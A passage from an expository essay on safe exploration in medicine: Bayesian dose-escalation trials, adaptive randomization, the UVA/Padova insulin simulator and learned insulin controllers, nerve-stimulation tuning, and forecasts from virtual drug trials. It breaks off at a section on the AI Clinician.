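A real trial allows every value of $a$, but three values are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the statisticians in the running example are too optimistic, and their skeleton is 1%, 4%, 9%, 25% and 49%. Allow the exponent $\exp(a)$ to be ½, 1 or 2, each with prior probability one third. That gives three candidate curves:

| Exponent | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
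|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (more toxic than guessed) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 1 (as guessed) | 1% | 4% | 9% | 25% | 49% |
| 2 (less toxic than guessed) | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6% | 24% |

Now three patients take dose 3 and one has a severe toxicity. If a curve has a toxicity rate of $p$ at that dose, the probability of this result under the curve is $3p(1-p)^2$.

| Exponent | Prior | Probability of the result | Prior × probability | Updated belief |
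|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1/3 | 0.441 | 0.147 | 64% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.224 | 0.075 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 3.5% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.230. The new estimate for dose 4 is the average over the curves, 0.64 × 50% + 0.325 × 25% + 0.035 × 6%, or about 40%. The other doses work the same way:

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
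| Estimate before | 4% | 8% | 13% | 27% | 48% |
| Estimate after | 7% | 14% | 22% | 40% | 62% |
| True rate | 2% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 70% |

With a target of 25%, the model would have started the trial at dose 4. After one injury at dose 3, it recommends staying at dose 3, and its estimate of the risk at dose 4 is correct, although nobody has taken that dose. The exact match is luck, but an injury at dose 3 always raises the estimate for dose 4 because the skeleton links the doses.

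Results at lower doses also affect the estimate. If six earlier patients had taken doses 1 and 2 unharmed, the estimate for dose 4 would be 35% instead of 40%.

The model can also be wrong. If all three patients on dose 3 had avoided toxicity, which happens 61% of the time, the model's estimate of the risk at dose 4 would have dropped to 20%, and both the model and the 3+3 rule would have recommended that dose.

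### Overdose control

Choosing the dose closest to the target treats a rate slightly too high as no worse than one slightly too low. Overdose control corrects this with a second test. A dose is allowed only if

$$P(p_i>\text{limit}\mid\text{data})\le\alpha$$

and 25% is a common choice for $\alpha$. This is the same pessimism as in SafeOpt, applied to a curve with one unknown.

In the worked example, the model estimates the rate at dose 3 as 22%, below the 25% limit. But it also gives a 64% probability to the curve with exponent ½, where the rate is 30%. Overdose control therefore bars dose 3, and the next patients get dose 2. The true rate at dose 3 is 15%, so this is a false alarm, and the trial needs more patients to correct it.

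Neither test helps much if the prior puts nearly all its probability on the wrong curve. If the statisticians had given the mildest curve, with exponent 2, a prior probability of 99% and split the rest between the other two, the model would still put 88% on the mildest curve after the same injury at dose 3. It would estimate the toxicity rate at dose 5 as 29%, closer to the target than at any other dose, and the probability that dose 5 exceeds the limit as 12%. Dose 5 would pass overdose control even though its true toxicity rate is 70%. A ban on skipping doses would limit the next patient to dose 4. This is a good reason to keep such crude rules alongside a model, and to start with a wide prior.

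### The AZD3514 comparisons

AZD3514 was an experimental drug for advanced prostate cancer. In its phase 1 trial, no patient below the top dose met the official definition of a dose-limiting toxicity, but nausea and vomiting made the higher doses hard to tolerate. In 2016, James and colleagues reanalysed the records, counting moderate or worse nausea or vomiting as dose-limiting. Because the original trial had kept doubling the dose despite these side effects, they had results from doses both above and below the maximum tolerated dose, which is unusual.

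The trial treated 28 patients at five dose levels. Toxicity occurred in none of six, none of six, one of six, three of six and four of four patients, respectively. With a toxicity limit of 33%, the maximum tolerated dose was the third level (1,000 mg once a day). In replays of the trial, the 3+3 rule and the continual reassessment method with each of six skeletons, from cautious to aggressive, all found the right dose.

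| Method | Patients | On doses too low | On doses too high | With a toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| CRM, sigmoidal skeleton | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CRM, conservative skeleton | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| CRM, each of the other four skeletons | 15 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| CRM, conservative skeleton, starting in groups of three | 17 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The first three CRM trials started with groups of two patients while 3+3 used groups of three, which may explain part of their apparent advantage. When James and colleagues also used groups of three with the conservative skeleton, it needed one fewer patient than 3+3 but had no fewer toxicities. Four of the skeletons also gave a fifth patient the fourth dose level after two of the first four patients had toxicities at that level. All these results come from one set of patients in one order, and a different order could have changed the ranking.

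In their 2021 study, James and colleagues addressed that problem by simulating 1,000 trials on each of eight dose-toxicity curves, four from real trials (including AZD3514) and four theoretical. This time both methods started with groups of three and neither could skip doses. The table gives the averages over all eight curves for 3+3 and for three of the six skeletons.

| Method | Right dose | Too low | Too high | No dose found |
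|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 50.0% | 37.2% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| CRM, conservative | 63.9% | 19.1% | 14.4% | 2.6% |
| CRM, dose-linear | 55.5% | 11.3% | 31.0% | 2.2% |
| CRM, aggressive | 53.9% | 14.0% | 29.4% | 2.6% |

The model finds the right dose more often than 3+3, but when it is wrong it is much more likely to recommend a dose that is too toxic. Even with the most cautious skeleton, it overshot three times as often as 3+3. Someone mainly concerned with missed hazards could reasonably prefer 3+3, though it would send more drugs into phase 2 at a dose too weak to work. None of these simulations used overdose control, which would presumably have narrowed the gap. They also measured only the dose each trial recommended, so they don't show which method injures fewer patients during the trial.

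The choice of skeleton mattered more than is clear from the averages. On the AZD3514 curve, 3+3 found the right dose 65% of the time. Two skeletons did better, at 71–72%, and the other four did worse, with the aggressive one at 35%. Even a skeleton identical to the true curve wasn't always best. When the true curve was sigmoidal, the sigmoidal skeleton found the right dose 33% of the time and the conservative one 50%. A prior can apparently be useful because it slows dose escalation, even if its estimates are inaccurate.

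### Eighty-four real trials

Unlike simulated trials, real trials often deviate from their rules. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) covers 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs, which act on specific molecules in the tumour. All had reached a maximum tolerated dose. Forty-one used 3+3 and 35 used an accelerated version that raises the dose faster at first. Only six used a modified continual reassessment method.

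On average, nine patients per 3+3 trial received more than the maximum tolerated dose, compared with ten in the accelerated trials and four in the model-based trials. The numbers who received less than that dose were similar, at 20, 19 and 23 respectively.

Halving the number of overdosed patients would be a real gain, but six trials are too few to establish it, and Le Tourneau and colleagues call their conclusions "hypothesis-generating". The model-based trials ended at 30 times their starting dose on average, compared with nine times for 3+3. They suspect that teams chose more aggressive designs for drugs with a wide safety margin in animals. A wide margin would itself reduce overdoses, so differences between the drugs could confound this comparison of trials, just as differences between patients can confound a comparison of treatments.

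Nine overdosed patients is also more than a strict 3+3 trial would usually have, and one trial had 40. In a few cases the researchers later lowered the maximum tolerated dose because toxicities appeared after the assessment period had ended, and no rule for raising doses could have reacted to them before they appeared.

Despite two decades of favourable simulations, few trials used models. In *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, Love, Brown and colleagues (2017) cite figures showing that models were used in 1.6% of phase 1 trials published in 1991–2006 and 6.4% of those published in 2012–2014. They also surveyed 200 clinicians, statisticians and others, of whom 79 replied. The most common obstacles were lack of training (57%), lead investigators' preference for 3+3 (53%) and too little money for design work before a grant arrives (50%). Some respondents had found model-based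 trials slower or larger.

Love and colleagues report another worry, that clinicians won't be able to overrule the model. In practice, its recommendation is a guideline, and the team agrees on the dose. So even where a prior model helps to choose doses for people, it is a model with one adjustable number, and doctors can refuse the next dose it recommends.

### Adaptive randomization

Dose escalation protects patients from a dose that is too high. A related idea, for trials that compare treatments, is to assign more new patients to whichever treatment is doing better. William Thompson proposed a way to do this in 1933, now called Thompson sampling. Each new patient gets treatment A with a probability equal to the current probability that A is better.

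The rule responds quickly to results. If the learner starts with uniform priors, and one patient does well on A and one does badly on B, the probability that A is better is already 5/6, so the third patient would get A with that probability.

A 1985 trial in Michigan tested a similar scheme on newborns with severe lung failure. The new treatment was ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The researchers in effect drew each assignment from an urn that started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. Each survival added a ball for the treatment used, and each death added a ball for the other. The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional care and died, which left three balls for ECMO and one for conventional care. The remaining ten babies all received ECMO and survived.

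The trial spared its patients almost as well as it could have, but its evidence was weak because the comparison group was a single baby. Other researchers ran further trials, including a British one in the 1990s that split babies evenly between ECMO and conventional care. About a third of those assigned to ECMO died, compared with well over half of those assigned to conventional care. Some of the babies assigned to conventional care might have lived if the first trial had convinced doctors.

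Whether adaptive randomization reduces treatment failures overall depends on which patients one counts. Suppose treatment fails in 30% of patients on A and 50% on B. An even trial of 100 patients has 40 failures. A trial that puts 80% of its patients on A needs about 164 patients to measure the difference as precisely, and it has about 56 failures. However, the 64 extra patients would have needed treatment anyway. If they had all received A after the even trial ended, the total would have been about 59 failures, or about three more than in the uneven trial. But patients outside the uneven trial wait longer for its result.

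The statisticians Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin argued in 2011 that assigning patients based on earlier patients' outcomes has little or no benefit when a trial compares two treatments. Donald Berry, a leading advocate of the method, replied that the case for it is stronger when a trial compares many treatments, since it can quickly move patients away from several bad ones. Chow and Chang (2008), in *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials*, add that the method works poorly for large trials and slow treatments because each assignment depends on earlier outcomes, and that the changing assignment probabilities make the final statistics hard to work out.

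When trying treatments can injure people, the main limitation of adaptive randomization is that it adjusts only after injuries happen. It has no prior model that could rule out a treatment before anyone takes it.

### SAFE-T

*Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* (Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) presents SAFE-T, a method that combines a safety test with a search for the most useful dose. It addresses two weaknesses of the older designs.

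The 3+3 design and the continual reassessment method look only at toxicity because they assume that the highest safe dose works best. For some newer drugs, such as those that act through the immune system, the benefit may level off or even fall as the dose rises. Both methods also usually treat all patients as alike. Suppose the 15% toxicity rate at dose 3 is an average over a trial in which one participant in five is a woman. The rate could be 10% in men and 35% in women, and a trial that ignored sex would recommend a dose well over the limit for women.

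SAFE-T has one model for toxicity and another for benefit. Both are Gaussian processes, like the one in SafeOpt, and both cover all the subgroups together, so results in men can inform the estimates for women without forcing them to be equal. Since there is no fixed skeleton, the curves can take many shapes. The trial then runs as follows:

1. An initial group takes the lowest dose, which the researchers presume to be safe.
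2. For each new patient, SAFE-T considers only the doses that the patient's subgroup has already tried and the next one up.
3. It removes every dose that fails a pessimistic safety test.
4. In the first stage, it gives the highest remaining dose if the subgroup hasn't tried it, and otherwise the dose whose toxicity is most uncertain.
5. In the second stage, it picks the remaining dose that looks most promising for the patient.

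The safety test for dose $d$ in subgroup $s$ is

$$\mu_s(d)+\nu\,\sigma_s(d)\le\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the limit on the toxicity rate, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it to the scale on which the model works, and $\mu_s(d)$ and $\sigma_s(d)$ are the model's estimate and uncertainty on that scale. The number $\nu$ sets the caution, and it grows with the number of patients still to treat. With 50 of them and a 5% allowance for any mistake in the whole trial, $\nu$ is about 3.1, so a dose must look safe even if its toxicity is three standard deviations worse than estimated. If no dose passes, patients get the lowest one, and after a set number of such cases the trial stops.

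Chien and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every dose given after the initial group is within the limit. Patients can still suffer severe toxicity, since a dose that causes it in 15% of patients is within a 25% limit. The proof depends on the prior model being right and the lowest dose being safe, and Chien and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions may be impossible to test.

At the end, SAFE-T scores each safe dose for each subgroup with a formula from earlier work by Peter Thall and John Cook:

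$$U=1-\left[\left(\frac{p_T}{\tau_T}\right)^r+\left(\frac{1-p_E}{1-\tau_E}\right)^r\right]^{1/r}$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of toxicity and benefit, $\tau_T$ is the highest acceptable toxicity, $\tau_E$ is the lowest acceptable benefit, and clinicians choose $r$ to reflect how they would trade toxicity against benefit. With $\tau_T = 25\%$, $\tau_E = 30\%$ and $r = 2$, if doses 2 and 3 of the running example both helped half of patients, dose 2 would score 0.26 and dose 3 would score 0.07. SAFE-T would recommend dose 2, whereas the older methods would aim for dose 3.

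In synthetic trials, SAFE-T generally did better than comparable methods on safety, benefit to participants and the accuracy of the final recommendation. Synthetic patients follow curves the researchers chose, so these trials test the algorithm more than its prior. The flexibility probably has a drawback too, because a trial with fewer than 100 participants, split into subgroups, has little data for learning a curve's shape. A skeleton that is roughly right supplies that shape without needing that data.

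### The FDA's position

US regulators accept model-based dose-finding but don't require it. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a non-binding draft from January 2026, is mainly about using Bayesian methods to show that a drug works. A short passage on cancer dose-finding lists several Bayesian designs, including the continual reassessment method and "model-assisted" designs, which are simpler to run because statisticians work out most of the decision rules before the trial.

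In the same passage, the FDA says that the maximum tolerated dose of a modern targeted drug may not be the right one to take into later trials. That supports methods that also model benefit, such as SAFE-T, which the draft doesn't mention.

In April 2026 the FDA asked for advice on a pilot programme for AI in early trials. Its request, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), lists dose escalation among the tasks that AI might improve. The FDA asked which trials would benefit most, giving first-in-human and cancer dose-escalation trials as examples, and how to measure AI's effect on side effects. The request does not specify what kind of model could recommend a dose or how accurate the model would have to be.

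The FDA planned to publish selection criteria in July and choose participants in August, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*. It had also arranged for two trials, by AstraZeneca and Amgen, to send it safety signals as they occurred, and had already received some from AstraZeneca's. This reporting could shorten the time between an injury and a decision to stop, but it doesn't involve a model choosing anyone's dose.

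The FDA then extended the deadline for comments by a month, to 29 June. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency received almost 240 responses. BIO, a biotechnology trade group, asked how the agency would distinguish AI that advises people from AI that decides alone, and whether an AI recommendation on dosing would require a formal change to the trial's protocol. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy thought the proposed three to six months were too short to produce meaningful results.

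It is unclear what happened to the pilot. Schell's November 2026 summary of federal trial initiatives, in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, lists the AstraZeneca and Amgen trials and the request for comments, but no launch. In September, the FDA (2026) began taking applications for an Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot, a separate programme.

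## Testing in a model first: insulin, nerve stimulation and virtual drug trials

The models in dose-finding trials have one adjustable number and guide the treatment of a few dozen patients. Diabetes researchers have had a far more detailed model since 2008, and they use it to test programs that dose insulin day and night with no doctor present.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they have to inject it or use a pump. About 9.5 million people had the disease in 2025, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a review of simulated trials. Too little insulin damages nerves and blood vessels over years, while too much can cause a seizure, a coma or death within hours. A learner with no prior knowledge would have to overdose people to find out which doses are dangerous.

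### The UVA/Padova simulator

An artificial pancreas has three parts: a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every few minutes, an insulin pump, and a control program that reads the sensor and sets the pump. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe a simulator for testing the control program, which they built at the universities of Virginia and Padova. It fits the strict definition of a world model. The state is the amount of glucose and insulin in different parts of the body, the action is a dose of insulin, and a set of equations gives the next state. For glucose in the blood, the equation is

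$$\frac{dG_p}{dt}=EGP+R_a-U_{ii}-E-k_1G_p+k_2G_t$$

Here $G_p$ is the glucose in the blood and $G_t$ is the glucose in tissues that exchange it more slowly, such as muscle. $EGP$ is the glucose the body produces, mainly in the liver, and $R_a$ is the glucose arriving from a meal. $U_{ii}$ is what the brain and red blood cells use, $E$ is what the kidneys remove, and the last two terms describe the exchange between blood and tissue. Insulin reduces the liver's output and makes the tissues take up more glucose.

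A virtual patient is one set of values for the constants in these equations. The simulator has 300 of them: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. A later version uses 13 differential equations and 36 constants per patient, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*. Two virtual patients who eat the same meal and take the same dose can reach quite different glucose levels, as real patients can.

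The simulator also models the equipment. Real sensor readings lag behind blood glucose, drift and contain noise, and insulin takes time to get from under the skin into the bloodstream. Kovatchev and colleagues compared their simulated sensor errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients and found no significant difference between the two distributions.

*Diabetes Technology*, a review, reports that simulating a day for one patient takes less than two seconds, so a day for all 300 virtual patients takes about ten minutes. Engineers can also run experiments that would be too dangerous to try on people. In one, Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump stuck at its highest rate until it had emptied its reservoir of 300 units of insulin, over six times what the average virtual adult needs in a day. The glucose of a very insulin-sensitive patient fell from a normal 110 mg/dl to 70,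 the usual threshold for low glucose, in 37.5 minutes. In a patient with low sensitivity, the same fall took more than two hours. Figures like these help engineers decide how quickly an alarm must sound.

The simulator can also reveal problems with a controller. Kovatchev and colleagues tested a common type that responds to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. It tended to give too much insulin after meals, and glucose fell too low a few hours later. An earlier study had found the same problem in people. A model-predictive controller, which received information about each meal in advance, generally avoided these lows. The comparison used one virtual patient, and Kovatchev and colleagues acknowledge that the first controller might have done better with different settings.

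### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing insulin controllers before human use. In April it allowed a human trial of an artificial pancreas when the only evidence that the controller was safe and effective came from simulation. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 varied virtual patients reflect the differences between people better than a small group of animals does.

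The FDA accepted the simulator for certain preclinical experiments but did not approve it the way it approves a drug, though many later papers call it "FDA-approved". The simulator can rule out controllers that fail, but those that pass still need clinical trials because good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in a person.

### From virtual patients to real ones

The first human tests were small. The University of Virginia (2008) announced in October that its researchers had tried the system on five patients at its hospital since late June, and that three more had taken part in a parallel study elsewhere.

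Eleven years later the FDA approved Control-IQ, a commercial system. UVA Health's *FDA approves UVA developed artificial pancreas* traces it to research at the same centre. Control-IQ predicts glucose about half an hour ahead and adjusts the pump accordingly. It is called a "hybrid" system because users still enter their meals.

The main measure of success is time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dl. The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports a six-month randomized trial with 168 people. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, or by about 2.4 hours a day. It stayed at 59% in the control group, which had a sensor and a pump but no program linking them.

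Later studies found similar gains. UVA Health's *UVA-Developed Artificial Pancreas Benefits Both Kids and Adults with Diabetes* (2023) reports a benefit of 2.8 hours a day over standard care in a combined analysis of three trials with participants aged 2 to 72. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* followed more than 9,000 users at home and found a rise of over ten percentage points that lasted all year. That study included only people with a full year of data, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on the system early.

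The result holds for more than one university's model. A group at Cambridge built its own simulator and virtual patients. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes how researchers use it to test rare but dangerous events, such as a sensor that drops out or a meal that the user forgets to enter. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery*, Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017) tested a Cambridge closed-loop system on adults whose diabetes was already well controlled. Their glucose was in the target range 76.2% of the time with the system and 65.6% with their usual pumps.

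For safety, the time spent too low matters more than the time in range, because a controller could reduce high glucose just by giving more insulin, causing dangerous lows in some patients. Instead, time spent low fell in the six-month trial and stayed at about 1% in the year of home use. But the improvement is modest. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomized trials and finds a gain of almost 12 percentage points in time in range, while daytime lows fell by only 0.22 percentage points, a change that could easily be chance. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* reports fewer severe lows than in historical data, but sensors and insulins have improved since those data were collected, which may explain part of the difference.

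None of these trials compared controllers developed with and without a simulator. They show that a research programme that began in simulation produced a safe and useful device. The number of injuries the simulator itself prevented is unknown.

### What the simulator left out

The 2008 virtual patients were less realistic than one might assume from their number. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the team had reliable data on how the constants vary together only for adults without diabetes. The team kept that variation and shifted the averages to values they thought right for diabetes. They assumed that children were more sensitive to insulin than adults, and adolescents less sensitive.

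The most worrying error was in low glucose, which the 2008 version underestimated, as *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* notes. Insulin's effect paradoxically grows as glucose falls below a certain level, and the original equations lacked this. In the 2013 version, the tissues take up glucose at the rate

$$U_{id}=\frac{\left[V_{m0}+V_{mx}X\,(1+r_1\cdot\text{risk})\right]G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t}$$

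where $X$ is the action of insulin and $V_{m0}$, $V_{mx}$, $K_{m0}$ and $r_1$ are constants. The new term, risk, is zero at or above the patient's usual glucose level. It grows as glucose falls and stops growing below 60 mg/dl. Setting it to zero everywhere gives back the 2008 equation. Dalla Man and colleagues also added glucagon, the hormone that tells the liver to release glucose when levels drop.

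An error in this direction can make researchers miss hazards, because a controller that gives too much insulin looks safer in the simulator than it would be in a person. By then, the simulator had been in use for five years, and 32 research groups had worked with it.

The early versions also ignored the time of day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, although a real person's sensitivity to insulin changes over the day. Dalla Man and colleagues say that the FDA had accepted both the 2008 and 2013 versions only for single-meal scenarios, and that results for several meals would not be realistic. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the model to a whole day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*.

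Exercise can lower glucose sharply, but *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* reports that the simulator doesn't model it either. A controller that passes every test in that simulator has therefore not been tested on the effects of exercise. Other researchers have used data from 20 real patients to build a separate virtual population that includes exercise.

### Learned insulin controllers

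Control-IQ follows rules that its designers wrote. In newer research, neural networks learn to dose insulin, and the simulator matters even more because the networks are both trained and tested in it.

The UVA Center for Diabetes Technology took a cautious approach with its Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, training the network to imitate an existing model-predictive controller. The network needs much less computing power than the original. In a trial published in 2024, 15 adults used each system for 20 hours, in random order. Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the original controller, and there were no serious adverse events. Because the network copied a proven controller and did no exploring, the trial can't show whether a system that discovers its own dosing policy would be safe.

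*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from 2026, is closer to full reinforcement learning. It combines a learned policy with model-predictive control and a limiter on the dose. The researchers tested it only on virtual patients, ten adults and ten children. They used Simglucose, a free program that reproduces the 2008 version of the simulator with 30 patients instead of 300. That version underestimates low glucose, so a policy trained on it could come to rely on doses that look safe only because of that error. The limiter may prevent this if its designers did not use the same equations to set it.

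Learned policies can also be fragile inside a simulator. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) built a benchmark of four simulated treatment tasks, including insulin dosing. Common reinforcement-learning algorithms performed inconsistently when virtual patients differed in how they responded to drugs and measurements were noisy or incomplete. These conditions also occur with real patients, who vary in other ways that no simulator includes.

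### Language models and clinical knowledge

Luo also tested whether language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families could dose insulin for virtual patients without training on the task. Some prompts described only the task, some added clinical knowledge about insulin, and some also told the model to reason step by step. Luo compared the models' doses with those of small reinforcement-learning agents trained in the simulator.

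The language models sometimes matched or beat the trained agents. A language model can use clinical knowledge from a written prompt, while building that knowledge into a reinforcement-learning agent usually takes a lot of engineering. Arai, Selby and colleagues drew statistical priors from language models for their cancer trial, but here a person supplies part of the prior knowledge in words and the model uses it to set a dose.

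But the models also mixed up units, chose unsafe doses, and had trouble with the delay between an injection and its effect. Labs report glucose in either mg/dl or mmol/l, which differ by a factor of 18, and the number for a pump rate per hour is 60 times the number for the same rate per minute. A unit error that large can kill a patient, and it might not show up in a good average score. Both model families date from 2024, so current models probably make such mistakes less often. A hard limit on the dose is still easy to add and would block the worst errors.

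In most of these tests, the language model acted as a policy rather than a world model. It recommended a dose but gave no probability of harm to compare with a safety threshold. To address this, the language model could propose doses and the simulator could screen out the dangerous ones.

### Nerve stimulation

Doctors treat some patients with Parkinson's disease or severe tremor by placing an electrode deep in the brain. They then have to find the right settings for the current, usually by trying one after another. The tremor persists if the current is too weak, but too strong a current can cause slurred speech, tingling or muscle contractions.

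Nerve stimulation suits SafeOpt and related methods, because the current can rise in small steps and nearby settings usually have similar effects. It has no equivalent of the insulin simulator, because nobody can write equations that predict how a particular patient's tremor will respond. The prior knowledge is mainly a safe starting point and the assumption that effects change smoothly.

Parisa Sarikhani and colleagues tested such a system in 2022 on 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and the program used each result to choose the next setting. In one version, a clinician first set the highest safe current. In the other, the program learned the tolerable limit using safe Bayesian optimization. The first version needed about 15 settings on average and the second about 18, so learning the limit added only a few tries.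 The best settings the program found suppressed tremor about as well as those the patients' doctors had chosen earlier. By the rule of three, though, a test on 15 patients cannot rule out a harm that affects one patient in five.

Eric Cole and colleagues came closer to testing in a model first with their 2024 method, SAFE-OPT. Strong stimulation impaired rats' memory of places, so the researchers set the safety limit at the current where an animal's performance began to suffer. They tuned the algorithm in a simulation based on data from a first group of rats, then used it on new ones. It found a high current without choosing any above the animal's limit, and it needed about as many tries as ordinary Bayesian optimization, which has no safety constraint. The new rats benefited from harm to the first group, which had shown the researchers where impairment began.

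Most side effects of stimulation fade when the current drops, so a program that raises the current slightly too far can usually correct the mistake by lowering it. Tissue damage is an exception, because too much electric charge can permanently destroy nerve cells. Clinicians guard against this with a fixed cap on charge density, commonly 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre in each pulse. Exploration is much easier to defend under such a cap, because the program tests the limits only of harms that it can undo.

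### Virtual drug trials

Several companies now offer to forecast the result of a drug trial before it ends. In an October Reuters report, *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, Beasley (2026) describes BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that builds virtual patients from genetic data, matches them to a trial's entry criteria and then tests a model of the drug on them. A virtual trial can take a month or less, compared with years for a real one.

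In July, BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials, and by October six had reported:

| Drug | BioinvestGPT's forecast | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran (muscular dystrophy) | No significant benefit | Yes |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Wainua (heart disease) | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab (heart disease) | Failure in its first trial | Yes |
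| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen (heart disease) | Success | No |

The company deserves credit for handing over its forecasts before the results were known, since it couldn't adjust them afterwards. Its forecast for del-desiran was also impressive. Novartis had expected the drug to bring in up to $5 billion a year, and its shares fell 11% when the trial failed.

Five out of six is still very little evidence. Someone who tossed a coin for each trial would do at least as well 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the company's true accuracy runs from 36% to nearly 100%, and narrowing it to about ten percentage points either side would take about 60 forecasts. Coin tossing is also too low a baseline. Four of the six drugs disappointed, if Wainua's weak benefit counts, so predicting disappointment every time would have been right for four drugs without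 any simulation.

If a company shares only the forecasts it is most confident in, its record on them will be better than its record on a random sample. And if a forecast gives only "success" or "failure" without a probability, it can't be used to check calibration, which a doctor would need to know to set a safety threshold.

More important for safety, all six forecasts were about whether a drug would work, not whether it would injure people. A treatment can do both. RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus but also caused bowel blockages in some of them. To predict benefit, a model has to get one main chain of causes right, from the drug to its target to the disease. Injury can come from any organ the drug reaches, through a mechanism nobody has thought of, and it is often rare. Suppose one late-stage trial in 20 reveals a serious unexpected harm. Six trials would then include no such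 case 74% of the time, so a forecaster could get all six right without being tested on predicting injury.

A detailed model can be wrong even about whether a drug works, as BioinvestGPT's was about pelacarsen. The drug lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, but it did not reduce major heart attacks and strokes in a large trial. Bragi Lovetrue, one of BioinvestGPT's founders, told Beasley that the company "got the mechanism wrong" because it had not accounted for inherited differences in the particle's size. Insulin researchers found similar gaps in their simulator, but they could compare it with patients' glucose levels and revise it, whereas BioinvestGPT learned of its mistake only after the trial had finished.

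A correct forecast of failure protects people indirectly, because patients in a doomed trial risk side effects for nothing. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, another simulation company, thinks it will probably be unethical by 2029 at the latest to run a trial that is likely to fail. But a wrong forecast of failure would go uncorrected if a company cancelled the trial because of it. BioinvestGPT also predicted that Biogen's litifilimab would fail in lupus and Takeda's zasocitinib in two bowel diseases. Results are due before the end of 2026. If the companies had cancelled the trials on this advice, the predictions would never have been tested.

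Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research, does not think AI is close to making definitive predictions. Diana Gallagher of Biogen points out that only two biologic drugs have been approved for lupus, so an algorithm trained on past trials could tend to predict failure. It might be right about most drugs and still miss the rare one that works.

### Why insulin control succeeded

Insulin researchers had equations for most of what determines where glucose comes from, where it goes and how insulin affects it. They could fit the constants to measurements from people. Their model still contained serious errors, including one about the harm that a controller most needs to avoid.

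Frequent measurement probably kept those errors from doing more damage. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every five minutes. If the model predicts that glucose will level off at 100, but glucose is still falling at 85, the controller can cut the insulin long before the patient is in danger. The model's prediction only has to be right for about an hour, because new readings then replace it.

Quick feedback also helped the system's developers, who could see within a day whether a controller behaved in a patient as it had in the simulator. They began with a handful of patients in hospital. A pump can't remove insulin it has delivered, but a patient whose glucose is dropping can eat sugar, so most early mistakes were reversible.

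Like insulin dosing, nerve stimulation gives quick feedback, but it has no comparable equations, so a learning algorithm has to start from a known safe setting and increase the stimulation in small steps. A drug trial with a single outcome after several years has neither quick feedback nor such equations, so its model has to be right from the start. Sepsis patients in intensive care have their blood pressure and blood chemistry measured around the clock, but doctors have no equations for sepsis as trustworthy as those for glucose, and a wrong dose can do permanent damage before the next reading. Researchers have therefore tried to learn how to treat sepsis from the records of earlier patients.

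## Learning from past patient records instead of new patients

Hospital records hold millions of treatment decisions and their outcomes, and a learner can study them without putting any patient at risk. Doctors often treat similar patients differently, so the records show the results of treatments that the learner would otherwise have to try itself. Records can replace this exploration only for treatments that doctors have already tried on similar patients, and only if the learner can work out what those treatments did. If records could replace all exploration, the argument that learning must injure people would fail.

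Sepsis has been the main test case for this idea. Doctors give septic patients intravenous fluids, to refill the circulation, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood, and too much can damage them. Nobody knows the best doses, and practice varies widely.

### The AI Clinician

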